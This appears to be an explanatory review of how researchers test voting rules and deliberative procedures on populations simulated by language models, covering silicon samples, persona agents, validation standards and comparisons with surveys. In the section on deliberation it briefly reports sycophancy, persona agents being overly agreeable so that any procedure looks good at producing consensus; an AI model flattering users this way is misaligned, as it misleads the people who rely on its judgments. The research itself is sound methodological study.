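# Testing value-aggregation procedures on populations simulated by language models

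## What simulated populations are and why people test procedures on them

A value-aggregation procedure is any method that turns many people's values or opinions into one collective answer. Familiar examples include elections and citizens' assemblies, which reach their answers through discussion. Some AI theorists have also proposed procedures for deciding what a powerful AI system should do on behalf of everyone it affects. Before anyone relies on a procedure, its designers need to know how it behaves, including how easily a determined minority can control the result and whether a second run would give the same answer. They can test this in trials with people, but trials are slow and expensive, and taking part can change the participants' views. A panel that has spent a weekend discussing nuclear power under one set of rules can't return to its original state of mind to try another.

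Researchers have begun to run value-aggregation procedures on simulated populations. A large language model, a program that generates text by predicting likely continuations, is given a description of a person and predicts how that person would answer. With a few hundred descriptions, a researcher can simulate an electorate at little cost and rerun it at will. Researchers don't yet know whether conclusions about procedures transfer from simulation to real people.

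### The procedures

In a vote, an aggregation rule is the formal step that maps individual ballots or rankings to a collective outcome. Plurality picks the option with the most first-place votes. The Borda count uses the whole ranking. With m options, each ballot gives m − j points to the option in position j, and the option with the highest total wins. Some rules fill several seats at once. Others are used in participatory budgeting, where residents choose which public projects to fund, and must select a set of projects that fits within a fixed budget.

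In a deliberative procedure, people discuss a question before their opinions are counted, or instead of having them counted. *Plurals* (Ashkinaze, Fry and colleagues, 2024), a software library for simulated group discussion, adopts a definition of deliberation from political theory: "mutual communication that involves weighing and reflecting on preferences, values, and interests". Discussion may change the opinions that the procedure has to combine, so its effects are harder to interpret than a tally. A deliberative poll tries to measure these effects by surveying a representative panel before and after it receives balanced information and discusses the question.

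A mediated consensus statement is a text that a third party, which may be a machine, drafts from participants' opinions in the hope that most of them can accept it. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known machine mediator, the Habermas Machine, whose statements earned higher ratings than those of human mediators in a large British study. Such systems often include an aggregation rule. On Low and colleagues' own platform, AI agents write and rank candidate statements, and the Schulze method, which compares statements head to head, picks the winner.

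Idealized reflection departs furthest from people's current views. Coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, would have an AI act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together. No trial with people can carry out that procedure in full, because nobody can give participants all the knowledge they lack or the extra years of growing up together.

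### From a population table to a ballot

To build a simulated population, researchers first choose a real population to imitate and a source of profiles for it. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) simulated a Korean public. They took 640 profiles from an existing collection of synthetic Korean personas, four for every combination of sex, age group, education and region. This gives each combination equal weight whatever its share of the population, so they compared the pool with national surveys group by group. Ashkinaze and colleagues instead draw a respondent from the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of US voters, and put that respondent's demographics and political positions into the prompt.

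Why not simply ask the model how Koreans or Americans would vote? Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, gave the reason when they introduced the technique. Write V for a vote and B for a personal background. A model that has learned from internet text has picked up some pattern linking backgrounds to votes, P(V | B), but also the internet's lopsided mix of backgrounds, P(B). A question without a profile blends the two. Taking the backgrounds from a representative survey replaces the second factor and leaves the first alone:

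P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B in the survey), summed over all backgrounds B.

The correction fixes only the mix of people. If the model is wrong about how retired farmers vote, simulating the right proportion of them will not help. The simulation also needs high algorithmic fidelity, Argyle and colleagues' term for how closely a conditioned model reproduces the patterns linking attitudes, groups and contexts in a human population.

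The researcher next writes each profile out as a prompt. An invented one for a participatory budgeting test might run:

> You are a 61-year-old woman in a coastal town of 20,000 people. You left school at 16, work part-time in a pharmacy and rent your home. You vote in most local elections and distrust large building projects. The town can afford one of three projects: a park, a clinic or a bus route. Rank them from best to worst and give your reason in one sentence.

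The model might return the ranking "bus route, clinic, park", with the reason that the last bus leaves before the pharmacy shuts.

Small choices in how the researcher asks a question can affect the answer as much as the persona's profile does. Earlier work had found models sensitive to the order of options, letter labels and rating scales, so Jang and colleagues gave each persona two positions as plain sentences, in random order and without letters or scales. They offered no neutral option. Each discussion had six agents, three on each side of the question, and ran for three rounds. In each round, every agent received the full transcript and spoke once. Between rounds, the agents voted privately, and their votes were kept out of the transcript.

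The last step feeds the answers to the procedure. Suppose that 100 agents rank the town's projects as follows.

| Agents | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Park | Bus route | Clinic |
| 35 | Clinic | Bus route | Park |
| 25 | Bus route | Clinic | Park |

The park wins under plurality with 40 first places, but the bus route wins under the Borda count with 125 points, against 95 for the clinic and 80 for the park. Both counts use the same ballots, so only the rule explains the different results. Comparisons like this are the main thing people hope to get from simulated populations.

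### Silicon samples, persona agents and digital twins

A silicon sample is a set of survey answers that a language model produces when told to answer as people with given attributes. The distribution of the answers is what matters. Argyle and colleagues, who coined the term and first compared such samples with human ones, said that algorithmic fidelity does not imply that a model can simulate a specific individual.

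A persona agent is a language model given a personal profile and asked to speak, vote or argue as that person. The members of the six-seat rooms were persona agents. Most persona agents do not represent a specific real person, which limits how researchers can check their accuracy. Researchers can compare the group with a real group, but there is no real pharmacy worker to ask whether she would have put the bus route first.

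A digital twin is a persona agent built from data on one real, identifiable respondent, so a researcher can check its answers against that person's. Jang and colleagues came close to this in a second experiment, with agents based on the records of 498 people who had answered the opening survey of a 2017 Korean deliberative poll on two nuclear reactors. The term also has looser uses. In *Testing Deliberative Democracy Through Digital Twins*, Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues apply it to a model of a whole community that is continuously updated with new data, like an engineer's digital twin of a jet engine.

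The same techniques are also used to represent people rather than to test procedures. An agent on the Habermolt platform interviews its user, then submits opinions and rankings while the user is away, and the user can edit or withdraw them. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) traces the idea of digital twins as political representatives back almost a decade, but favors using them as aids to collective reasoning. The outcome of a test on a simulated population binds nobody, but as Low and colleagues point out, the people a simulation imitates usually cannot see or correct the views it attributes to them.

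### Virtual democracy, an earlier version

The idea of letting models of voters vote predates current chatbots. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) used about 18 million pairwise choices from 1.3 million people, collected by Moral Machine, a website that asked visitors whom a driverless car with failed brakes should spare. An algorithm used each person's choices to learn a model of that person's preferences over all possible dilemmas, and a further step merged these models into one summary model. When a new dilemma came up, the system would derive the voters' likely rankings from the summary model and apply a voting rule. The approach became known as virtual democracy.

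Their aim was to automate decisions, not to compare rules, but one of their theorems is relevant to testing. They assumed that each option has a typical appeal, and that each voter ranks the options by that appeal plus independent random noise, with the same spread for every option. In such a population, the option with the highest typical appeal wins, or at least ties, under plurality, the Borda count and every other rule that treats voters alike, treats options alike and ensures that moving up a ballot never hurts an option. That model could not produce the town in the table, where plurality and Borda give different winners. The builder of a simulated population can therefore determine the result of a comparison between voting rules, without noticing, by choosing how opinions vary.

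In *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019) studied which voting rules tend to give the same result on predicted preferences, which contain errors, as on people's true preferences. They proved that the Borda count is robust in this sense, but that rules are not if they must follow the majority's head-to-head choices whenever those choices form a consistent ranking. Whether an error in the simulated voters changes the result can therefore depend on the rule being tested.

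*Generative Social Choice* (2023) notes that the models used in work on driverless cars, food donations and kidney exchange predicted preferences over fixed alternatives and generated no new ones. A language model can also write arguments and draft compromises, which made it possible to simulate deliberation and the drafting of consensus statements.

### The case that advocates make

The political scientist Špecián makes the fullest argument for the method in *Digital Homunculi* (2024). Democratic theory, Špecián argues, has plenty of new designs but a severe shortage of tests, and no carmaker would launch a car with so little testing. Špecián calls this shortage the "experimentation bottleneck". A deliberation experiment with a few dozen to a few hundred participants often costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. Studies can take years, and the need for informed consent favours designs simple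 enough to explain. Reformers must then choose between institutions with known faults and untried replacements, and they tend to keep what they have.

Novelli and colleagues describe further problems with real deliberations that more money would not solve. Participants who know that others are watching may drift towards the dominant view. Organizers cannot adjust the rules halfway through, and results from one town's politics may not apply to another's. They propose a simulated "sandbox" in which researchers vary how a citizens' panel recruits its members, how many rounds it holds or how actively a facilitator intervenes. Researchers would first calibrate the model by replaying a past event, such as a completed participatory budgeting round, and comparing the predicted outcome with the real one. The proposal excludes reporting and follow-up from the simulation because they depend too much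 on local context. The commentary contains no simulation results, only examples of what a simulation "might" show. *A replica for our democracies* (2026), a longer paper by the same five authors, develops the proposal further.

The most tangible advantage is that experiments are easy to repeat. In *A deliberation experiment*, a worked example for the R package LLMRagent, three agents discuss a one-year trial of the four-day week and then vote privately. The third member is a finance director fixated on costs in half of the runs and an even-tempered human-resources generalist in the other half. Each version runs five times, and the software records every word. If the other two members were people, they would already know the arguments by the second session. However, the repetition is exact only as long as the model stays the same. Companies update their models often, and Špecián concedes that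 the simulated subjects may change between experiments or even during one. Running an open model on one's own machines avoids this, but the model is sometimes less capable.

Simulation also makes it easy to test different rules on the same voters. In *PoliticalSim*, Onami, Takayanagi and colleagues (2026) had electorates of 100 agents choose among seven invented parties under five electoral systems, from single-member plurality to proportional representation. The agents voted once without information about one another and again after receiving the first-round totals, an experiment no country could run. However, the second prompt discussed wasted votes and named the likely winners under plurality and the related multi-seat system, while the proportional version mentioned the poll but named no likely winners. Onami and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison therefore captures the effect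 of the guidance as well as the polling information. Any rule has to be described to the agents in text, and the wording can cause some of the effect that a researcher attributes to the rule.

Some conditions cannot ethically be tested on human subjects, whatever the budget. Špecián mentions pushing a political system to its limits and testing whether it can settle bitter conflicts between identity groups. Špecián also suggests instructing agents to look for loopholes in a proposed institution, as ambitious politicians would. The ethical advantage of simulation depends on the premise that present AI systems are not conscious and so cannot be harmed as human participants can. The paper treats this premise as the current consensus.

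Advocates differ, sometimes within a single paper, over how much human testing they expect simulation to replace. Špecián's introduction says synthetic data may precede, complement "and even" replace studies with people, but the detailed plan is more modest: simulate widely, discard the weak designs, and leave final validation to human participants. *Too Open for Opinion* (2025) likewise presents simulated citizens as a low-cost pilot before fieldwork. The LLMRagent example is more modest still and describes its agents as models of discourse, not of people. Špecián worries about institutions that hardly exist yet, such as quadratic voting, in which each additional vote on an issue costs the voter more than the last. Simulated trials are most tempting for such designs, where human evidence is scarcest, but a model has few records of real people using them and may produce a plausible but wrong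 account of their behaviour.

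## When a result from simulated people carries over to real ones

A conclusion about procedures transfers if it holds for real people as well as for the personas that produced it. The simulation does not have to resemble life in every respect. *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) takes the standard of operational validity from older simulation research, which requires a model's output to be accurate enough for its intended purpose across the cases it is meant to cover. In a small town, for example, the council may want to know which project will win the vote, while a reformer wants to know whether the Borda count would serve residents better than plurality does. The same personas could lead to a correct answer for the council and a wrong one for the reformer.

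### Five things a simulation can get right

A simulated vote can match a real one in five respects. One is the marginal distribution, which is the share of a population giving each answer to a single question. Another is the answer profile, which is one respondent's complete set of answers, treated as a single point. The table shows all five for the town that must choose between a park, a clinic and a bus route.

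| What should match | What a match would mean in the town |
|---|---|
| Each person's answer | Every digital twin ranks the projects as its own resident does |
| The marginal distribution | The right share of personas puts the park first |
| The joint distribution of answer profiles | The right share of personas holds each combination of views, such as wanting the park and opposing higher taxes |
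| The procedure's outcome | The Borda count picks the same project from simulated and real ballots |
| The ranking of rival procedures | The rule that leaves personas more satisfied also leaves residents more satisfied |

D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi (2026), in *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples*, sort the checks on survey data in a similar way. Their predictive validity compares answers person by person, and their distributional validity compares marginal distributions. Substantive validity covers the relationships that a later analysis depends on, such as differences between age groups. They write it as

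A(Y, X) ≈ A(Ỹ, X),

where Y stands for the real answers, Ỹ for the simulated ones, X for the respondents' characteristics and A for the analysis. They decline to merge the three into one score, because the weights would be arbitrary and a good total could hide a failure on the property that a study needs.

The same notation applies to aggregation rules, since they are also a kind of analysis. The outcome of a rule F transfers if F(Ỹ) = F(Y). To compare F with another rule G, let U(F, Y) measure how well F serves people with values Y. The comparison transfers if U(F, Ỹ) − U(G, Ỹ) has the same sign as U(F, Y) − U(G, Y), even if the scores computed from Ỹ are inaccurate.

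If the personas reproduce the exact distribution of complete ballots, every rule that treats voters alike gives the same outcome as it would with the real residents' ballots. This holds even if no persona matches its own resident, because such a rule depends only on how many voters cast each ballot. Real simulations don't reproduce the distribution exactly, so they can be fairly accurate in one respect and inaccurate in another.

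### How success in one respect can hide failure in another

Suppose 50 residents want the park and 50 want the clinic, and the simulation predicts the wrong choice for every one of them. The marginal distribution is still exactly right, with 50 for each. Now suppose 90 residents want the park and 10 want the clinic, but all 100 personas want the park. The simulation is right about 90 of the 100 residents but shows no support for the clinic.

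D'Ecclesiis and colleagues found a milder version of this in real data. They gave four language models the profiles of people who had answered a 2024 European Union survey about AI at work, and compared the models with conventional statistical methods trained on the real answers. The trained methods predicted individuals best, but their predictions were much less spread out than the answers. Among the language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest individual error, while others came closer to the real spread on some measures. For the trained methods, the loss of spread is partly a matter of arithmetic. The variance of real answers has two parts:

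Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | X]) + E[Var(Y | X)].

The prediction with the smallest expected squared error is E[Y | X], the average answer of people with profile X. The variance of this prediction across profiles is only part of the total variance in people's answers. The rest is disagreement among people with the same profile, which an election also has to count.

A simulated population can have the right marginal distributions but the wrong joint distribution, and some rules are sensitive to the difference. Suppose a town of 100 residents can fund two of three projects. Sixty residents approve of the park, 50 of the bus route and 40 of the clinic. All 50 supporters of the bus route also like the park, and the clinic's 40 supporters like nothing else. A rule that funds the two most approved projects picks the park and the bus route, which gives 60 residents at least one project they like. A rule that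 maximizes that number picks the park and the clinic, which satisfy all 100. If a simulation reproduces each project's approval rate but makes the approvals independent, the park and the bus route satisfy about 80 personas and the park and the clinic about 76, so both rules pick the park and the bus route. The designer would conclude that the choice of rule makes no difference, but in the real town it determines whether the clinic's 40 supporters get any project they like.

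A simulation can easily match the real distribution of answers to each question while missing the correlations between questions. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of language models as survey respondents, includes a comparison method that draws each answer separately from the real distribution for that question. This method is the strongest of the audit's comparison methods on distributions and the weakest on correlations. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) reviews several studies in which publics simulated by language models failed to match the correlations between survey questions, even after persona prompting or further training. A separate measure, the respondent coverage gap, concerns real people whose answer profiles are not close to those of any persona.

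Hung, Midha and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences*, found the same split in a task closer to voting. They repeated six published experiments in which people chose between invented options, such as candidates or climate agreements, that varied in several attributes at once. Each agent received the demographics of one original participant and saw the same pairs of options. The agents often matched how often people chose each attribute, and sometimes the direction of its effect, but matched whole combinations of attributes and individual choices poorly. Hung and colleagues chose affordable models such as GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so newer ones may do better.

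A simulation can produce every ballot correctly and still rank the procedures wrongly, because a ranked ballot does not record how strongly people feel. In the earlier example with 100 ballots, plurality chose the park, the first choice of 40 voters, and the Borda count chose the bus route, the first choice of 25 and the second choice of the other 75. Suppose that real residents rate their first choice 10 out of 10, their second choice 1 and their last choice 0. Average satisfaction is then 4.0 with the park and 3.25 with the bus route, which favours plurality. If personas with identical rankings rate their second choice 5 instead, the park still averages 4.0 but the bus route averages 6.25, so the Borda count looks better.

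Simulations can also rank options correctly when their numerical estimates are wrong, and some of the most encouraging evidence is of this kind. Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, describe a test by Hewitt and colleagues on 70 survey experiments with representative American samples. GPT-4 predicted how much each experimental treatment would change people's answers. It scored 91% on a correlation measure adjusted for measurement error, compared with 84% for laypeople. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, notes that the raw predictions overestimated the effects and needed scaling down. The raw predictions could therefore still help someone choose between two treatments, but not estimate the benefit of either. However, the treatments were survey materials, and a change of voting rule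 is a different sort of intervention.

### One distortion, two electorates

One simple distortion gives every persona the majority answer of its demographic group. In each of two example electorates, 100 voters choose between A and B, with 60 voters in group 1 and 40 in group 2. In the first electorate, 55% of group 1 and 30% of group 2 favour A. In the second, 70% of both groups favour A. The last column shows 20 seats divided in proportion to the votes.

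| | Group 1 votes for A | Group 2 votes for A | Total, A to B | Seats, A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First electorate, real voters | 33 of 60 | 12 of 40 | 45 to 55 | 9 to 11 |
| First electorate, personas | 60 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 60 to 40 | 12 to 8 |
| Second electorate, real voters | 42 of 60 | 28 of 40 | 70 to 30 | 14 to 6 |
| Second electorate, personas | 60 of 60 | 40 of 40 | 100 to 0 | 20 to 0 |

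In the first electorate, the distortion moves 15 votes and reverses the majority vote. In the second, it moves 30 votes, and the majority winner is still correct. But in a proportional body, the error is three seats in the first electorate and six in the second, where B's supporters lose all their representation. The harm an error does therefore depends on both the rule and the population, and a single accuracy figure for the personas cannot measure it.

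The personas in the first electorate are also the best possible predictors of individual votes from group membership alone. They match 61 voters, 33 in group 1 and 28 in group 2. Personas that instead answered at random, favouring A at their group's true rate, would match only 53.5 voters on average, but their expected total is 45 to 55, the correct result. Choosing between the two simulations by individual accuracy would therefore favour the one that elects the wrong candidate.

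No current model produces personas quite as uniform as these invented ones, but some tend toward that uniformity. Jang and colleagues gave personas a survey that asked for a first and a second choice from a list. Two GPT-6-sol personas of the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same pair 46 to 47% of the time, compared with 4 to 8% for two real respondents matched in the same way.

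### Errors that average out and errors that do not

Personas that answer at random also make mistakes. With 100 of them in the first electorate, A would win by chance in about one run in eight. With 1,000 in the same proportions, A would win in fewer than one run in a thousand. A larger sample makes these errors less likely to change the result because they are independent, meaning that one persona's mistake doesn't change the chance of another's. Personas that give the majority answer would elect A however many the researcher added.

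Most simulated populations contain some of both kinds of error. Suppose each persona's answer differs from that of the person it stands for by an error with variance σ². Across the models and prompts that the researcher might have chosen, the errors average zero, and any two personas' errors have correlation ρ. The sum of n errors has n variance terms and n(n − 1) covariance terms, so dividing by n² gives the variance of the mean error:

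Var(mean error) = (1/n²)[nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] = (σ²/n)[1 + (n − 1)ρ].

If the correlation ρ between the personas' errors is zero, the variance of the average error is σ²/n, which shrinks towards zero as the population grows. If ρ is positive, the variance approaches ρσ² instead. For example, suppose residents rate the clinic from 0 to 100 and the errors have a standard deviation σ of 20 points. With 100 personas, the standard deviation of the average error is 2 points if the errors are independent and 6.6 points if their correlation is 0.1. With 10,000 personas, it falls to 0.2 points if the errors are independent, but only to 6.3 if their correlation is 0.1. At that correlation, an average over any number of personas is no more precise than an average over ten independent ones.

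Shared error is likely because all the personas usually come from one model and one prompt template. Changing the model or the template can reveal it, but rerunning the same simulation does not. Cummins re-examined one of Argyle and colleagues' original tests with 66 defensible set-ups and measured how well the links between simulated answers matched the links between human ones. The correlation ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, so a researcher who tried only one set-up could have reported either figure. Averaging over several models helps only if they err in different ways. Developers train on overlapping text, so their models may share errors. An error common to every available model adds a bias that the formula leaves out, because it assumes that errors average zero.

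An error that personas share can be harmless when comparing procedures. If they rate every result ten points too high, the difference between two procedures stays the same. Researchers hope for this when they use simulators such as AlpacaFarm, which replaces human feedback in comparisons of ways to train chatbots. The error does not cancel if it favours one procedure. For example, personas that all like moderate, well-phrased compromises would rate any procedure that ends in a drafted consensus statement too highly. If this put the wrong procedure ahead, a larger sample would only make the researcher more confident in the mistaken result.

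### Why deliberation needs more than accurate opinions

The result of a deliberation depends both on the opinions people bring and on how they respond to one another. A simulated town might match the real one's starting split, with 60 people for the park and 40 for the clinic. In the real town, the clinic's supporters have the better arguments and win over 15 people, so the clinic wins 55 to 45. Simulated agents that always gave way to the larger side would end at 100 to 0 for the park, while agents that never changed their minds would stay at 60 to 40.

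The one guarantee that held for voting also fails for discussion. Exchanging two residents' ballots leaves the count unchanged, but if a doctor and a bus driver exchange opinions before a discussion, the group hears different reasons from speakers with different authority and may reach a different conclusion.

Jang and colleagues set two conditions for simulated deliberation. Agents must reproduce how opinions vary across demographic groups, and they must respond to one another, so that the exchange shapes their conclusions. A transcript alone cannot show that agents meet the second condition, because they may change position for reasons unrelated to their peers. The researchers therefore ran a control, the sealed monologue, in which each agent sees only its own earlier turns. In five of six models, the sealed groups ended in nearly the same place on average as the groups that talked. Only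 a comparison with a real panel can show whether agents that pass this test respond as people do.

Simulated agents can produce results that look accurate but come from mechanisms unlike human ones, which Anthis and colleagues call "alienness". This might not matter to someone predicting a single panel's verdict, but someone comparing procedures changes the rules of discussion and relies on the agents to react as people would. If agents matched one panel for the wrong reasons, we have little reason to expect a match under different rules. Anthis and colleagues also warn of sycophancy, a tendency to please the user that comes partly from how developers train chatbots. Agents that are too agreeable could make any procedure look good at producing consensus.

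Interaction can also magnify small faults. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, had agents play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate. They wrote the same persona in different formats, including plain prose and a table. Changing only the format moved GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by 76 percentage points but moved another model's rate by one point, a difference that could only be found by testing both models.

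Most existing validation has little bearing on open discussion. *Too Open for Opinion* reports that only 11 of 53 simulation studies included any free text, and four relied mainly on it. The others had models choose from fixed answers.

### What researchers ask for before trusting a simulation

Larooij and Törnberg propose three minimum requirements for validating a simulation. The check must address the outcome or mechanism that the simulation is meant to inform. The evidence must come from human data or from experimental benchmarks registered in advance. The results must hold over several runs and, where feasible, after changes to the main settings. For a test of voting rules, the first requirement excludes much evidence that seems relevant. For example, judges may be unable to tell the personas' reasons from human writing even when the personas' ballots don't match those of real people.

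Published work often falls short of this minimum. Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 studies of interacting language-model agents and found that 15 relied only on subjective judgments, such as whether the behaviour seemed believable. In some studies, another language model made the judgments. Most studies based their results on a single run. A single coder classified the studies for the review. The search ended in March 2025, so practice may have improved since.

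Cost is part of the explanation. Larooij and Törnberg estimated that a run with 100 agents, each having ten interactions at each of 100 steps, would cost $5 with OpenAI's cheapest model in June 2025 and $100 with a stronger one. Testing every combination of ten values for each of two settings, with ten repetitions, would raise those totals to $5,000 and $100,000. Cost is a weaker excuse for ballots, because a hundred personas voting once need 100 calls to the model instead of 100,000, which would cost about half a cent at the cheaper rate.

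Ye and colleagues propose that the amount of testing should depend on the claim. When a simulation is used only to suggest hypotheses, researchers need to check that its result does not depend on a single prompt, random seed or model. To support a claim about why something happens, they need to vary the agents' memory, how the agents interact and what is measured. Policy advice needs the most testing, because readers may mistake a simulated effect for a forecast. Recommending a voting rule to a city is policy advice, even if the simulation began as an exploration.

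Robustness checks can't replace human data, because a simulation can give the same wrong result under every variation tested. Some human data are also a weak test. The model may have been trained on the published study it is supposed to reproduce, in which case its success reflects memory. For this reason, Hung and colleagues treat their agents' agreement with well-known experiments as an upper limit. Anthis and colleagues recommend testing on data from after the model's training or on results not yet public. They also recommend registering simulated predictions before collecting the human data, ideally alongside forecasts by human experts. In a test of aggregation procedures, researchers would publish the predicted winner and the predicted ranking of the rules before the real vote.

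Researchers also need to say whose behaviour they are predicting. *Whose Personae?* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 63 studies that used personas with language models. Only 35% discussed whether the personas were representative, and 43% targeted a general population without defining it. This omission matters because, as the two-group example shows, the same error in the personas would change the result of a majority vote in one electorate but not in another.

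Anthis and colleagues consider current simulations good enough for pilot studies and exploratory work, where missing an idea can be worse than following a false lead. Larooij and Törnberg also see early theorizing as the most promising use, but they doubt that such simulations can yet contribute either theory or empirical findings. The two papers differ most over studies that nobody could run with people, such as a large-scale change of government policy. Anthis and colleagues suggest partial validation, testing components of the simulated system on human participants. For a voting reform, researchers might check the ballots in one experiment and the reactions to campaign messages in another. The whole simulation could still fail even if each component passed, because the remaining errors may combine in a way that neither experiment measured.

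## Comparisons with public opinion surveys

A simulated population is easiest to check against surveys, because the real answers already exist. A researcher asks the personas the same questions and compares the share giving each answer with the survey's, first for the whole population and then for each group. Most such comparisons test marginal distributions, but only some also test how answers to different questions are related, which many aggregation rules depend on.

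### The GPT-3 study and its early critics

In 2022, Argyle and colleagues set four criteria for algorithmic fidelity. Readers should be unable to tell the model's answers from human ones, and should be able to infer a persona's background from what it writes. The answers should follow naturally from that background in content and tone. The links between attitudes, characteristics and behaviour should match those in human data. This last criterion matters most for testing aggregation procedures, because a persona can sound convincing and still vote differently from the people it simulates.

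"Out of One, Many" tested GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020. In one test, the model listed words that particular Americans might use to describe Democrats and Republicans, and human judges attributed its lists to people about as often as they did lists people had written. In another, it predicted a missing survey answer from a respondent's other answers, and the associations between answers were nearly as strong as in the human data. The best-known test used respondents' backgrounds from the American National Election Studies to predict their votes in three presidential elections. GPT-3 predicted roughly nine in ten individual votes correctly and did worst on independents who leaned to neither party.

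The vote shares were less impressive. GPT-3 gave the Republican candidate 39% in 2012 (the respondents' actual share was 40%), 43% in 2016 (actual 48%) and 47% in 2020 (actual 41%). A model that gets 90 of 100 votes right can still overstate a candidate's share by six points if eight of its ten mistakes favour that candidate.

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared nine models' answers to about 1,500 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys with the answers of 60 demographic groups. The models' answers were an especially poor match for those of older people, widowed people and Mormons. Telling a model to answer as a member of a group narrowed the gap but did not close it.

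*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) found that models favoured whichever option was labelled "A". With the options shuffled, the answers were spread almost evenly, whatever the question. Such a model will seem to resemble any group whose opinions are evenly divided.

In 2024 Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues asked ChatGPT to rate social and political groups as particular American survey respondents would. The average ratings were close to the real ones, but individual ratings varied much less than those of real respondents, and the same prompt gave different results three months later. All of these models are now several generations old, and studies from 2026 show which of their faults remain in newer models.

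### Totals that are closer than their parts

Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, compared a wide range of models with more than 17,000 Americans who had answered 30 policy questions in 2021. The best models matched about 72% of individual answers, making roughly a third fewer errors than always guessing the majority opinion would.

The estimates of total support were more useful. Gemini 2.0 Flash was off by 8 points on average and identified the majority side correctly on 25 of the 30 issues. Granite 4 Small, an IBM model, was off by 13 points on average but identified the majority side correctly on 28, because its larger errors mostly fell on questions where they could not change which side won. Choosing between the two by average error would therefore have selected the worse model for simulating yes-or-no referendums.

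The estimates were much worse within each party. The table gives the median error over the 30 questions, in percentage points, for four of the models.

| Model | All respondents | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 6.5 | 11.7 | 11.2 | 30.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.7 | 20.0 | 13.6 | 33.3 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 8.4 | 12.4 | 15.7 | 23.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 9.7 | 10.9 | 20.7 | 19.0 |

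Gemini 3 Flash seems to have done well overall because its errors about the parties largely cancelled. An overall estimate can be closer to the truth than the estimate for every group only if the groups' errors point in opposite directions. Shor and colleagues attribute the pattern to stereotypes, since the models relied heavily on a respondent's party and much less on the rest of the profile. A simple majority vote might still give the right result despite these errors, but a procedure that passes a proposal only if most Democrats and most Republicans accept it would not, because it never adds the two groups together.

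Every model in the study was less accurate for Republicans than for Democrats. Shor and colleagues also argue that accuracy falls for rare groups such as Black Republicans, but their figures for GPT-3.5 Turbo support this only in part. The average error was 27 points for Black Republicans and 29 for white Republicans, so party seems to matter more than rarity. But the model correctly predicted the majority view on only half of the issues for Black Republicans, compared with 83% for white Republicans.

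### Reordering a profile

A profile lists facts such as age, religion and party, and their order carries no information about the person. Shor and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the profiles of 200 respondents in 100 random orders, without changing the wording of the facts. On 13 of the 30 questions, the highest and lowest estimates of public support were at least 10 points apart. Estimated support for allowing abortion only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the mother's life ranged from 21% to 41%.

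The reordering changed which side had a majority on two questions, so a researcher who happened to use an unusual order would have reported the wrong result. Support for cutting police spending ranged from 36% to 52%, and support for joining a Pacific trade agreement ranged from 44% to 58%.

These are the extremes of 100 runs, though, and most runs fell within a few points of the average. With only 200 respondents, some of the spread may also be chance variation that would have appeared without reordering. GPT-3.5 Turbo is an old model, and the test included no newer one, but newer models can also be sensitive to presentation, as Ye and colleagues found when they rewrote GPT-5.2's personas in a different format. Running a simulation under several orders takes little effort and gives a designer a range of results instead of a single figure.

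### Near-unanimous publics

The Pew Research Center, which surveys Americans on politics and society, published an experiment in September 2026. Its researchers gave AI models profile information to create digital twins, then compared the twins' answers with the results of high-quality polls. They included topical questions, examined how the twins expressed certainty and factual knowledge, and checked how much the results depended on the choice of model. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that the twins estimated public opinion poorly and were especially unreliable for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults.

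Smith's *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026) reports that the twins also exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal. Personas that simply give their group's majority answer would show both faults, as in the two invented electorates of the previous section. Groups that lean in opposite directions would appear further apart, and groups that lean the same way would appear unanimous.

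The Pew Research Center has a stake in the question because it interviews people for its surveys. In a question-and-answer piece from May 2026, it accepted that AI may come to imitate people's answers more accurately, but held that the point of polling is to ask real people. Better simulations would therefore not change its practice. However, its finding about Republicans is also supported by Shor and colleagues, who work at universities and found the same weakness with different data and models.

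Most of this evidence is American, but Jang and colleagues compared their personas with Korean surveys, and Lam, Voo and Ma (2026) studied Singapore in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*. They gave GPT-5.4 the demographic profiles of 2,012 participants in Singapore from the World Values Survey, an international study of beliefs. For each person, the model answered 27 of the survey's questions 30 times. The questions covered immigration and whether acts such as divorce or tax evasion can be justified.

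Researchers usually ask a persona one question, or a small block of questions, and then clear the model's memory before the next. Lam and colleagues, who were mainly interested in speed, call this slow sampling. They compared it with a fast version, in which the persona answers the whole questionnaire in one call. The fast version took 50 hours instead of 335 and cost about $300 instead of $600.

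| | Slow | Fast |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the mean answer, in standard deviations | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Share of the real standard deviation kept | 24% | 23% |
| Match with real links between immigration answers (correlation) | 0.28 | 0.42 |
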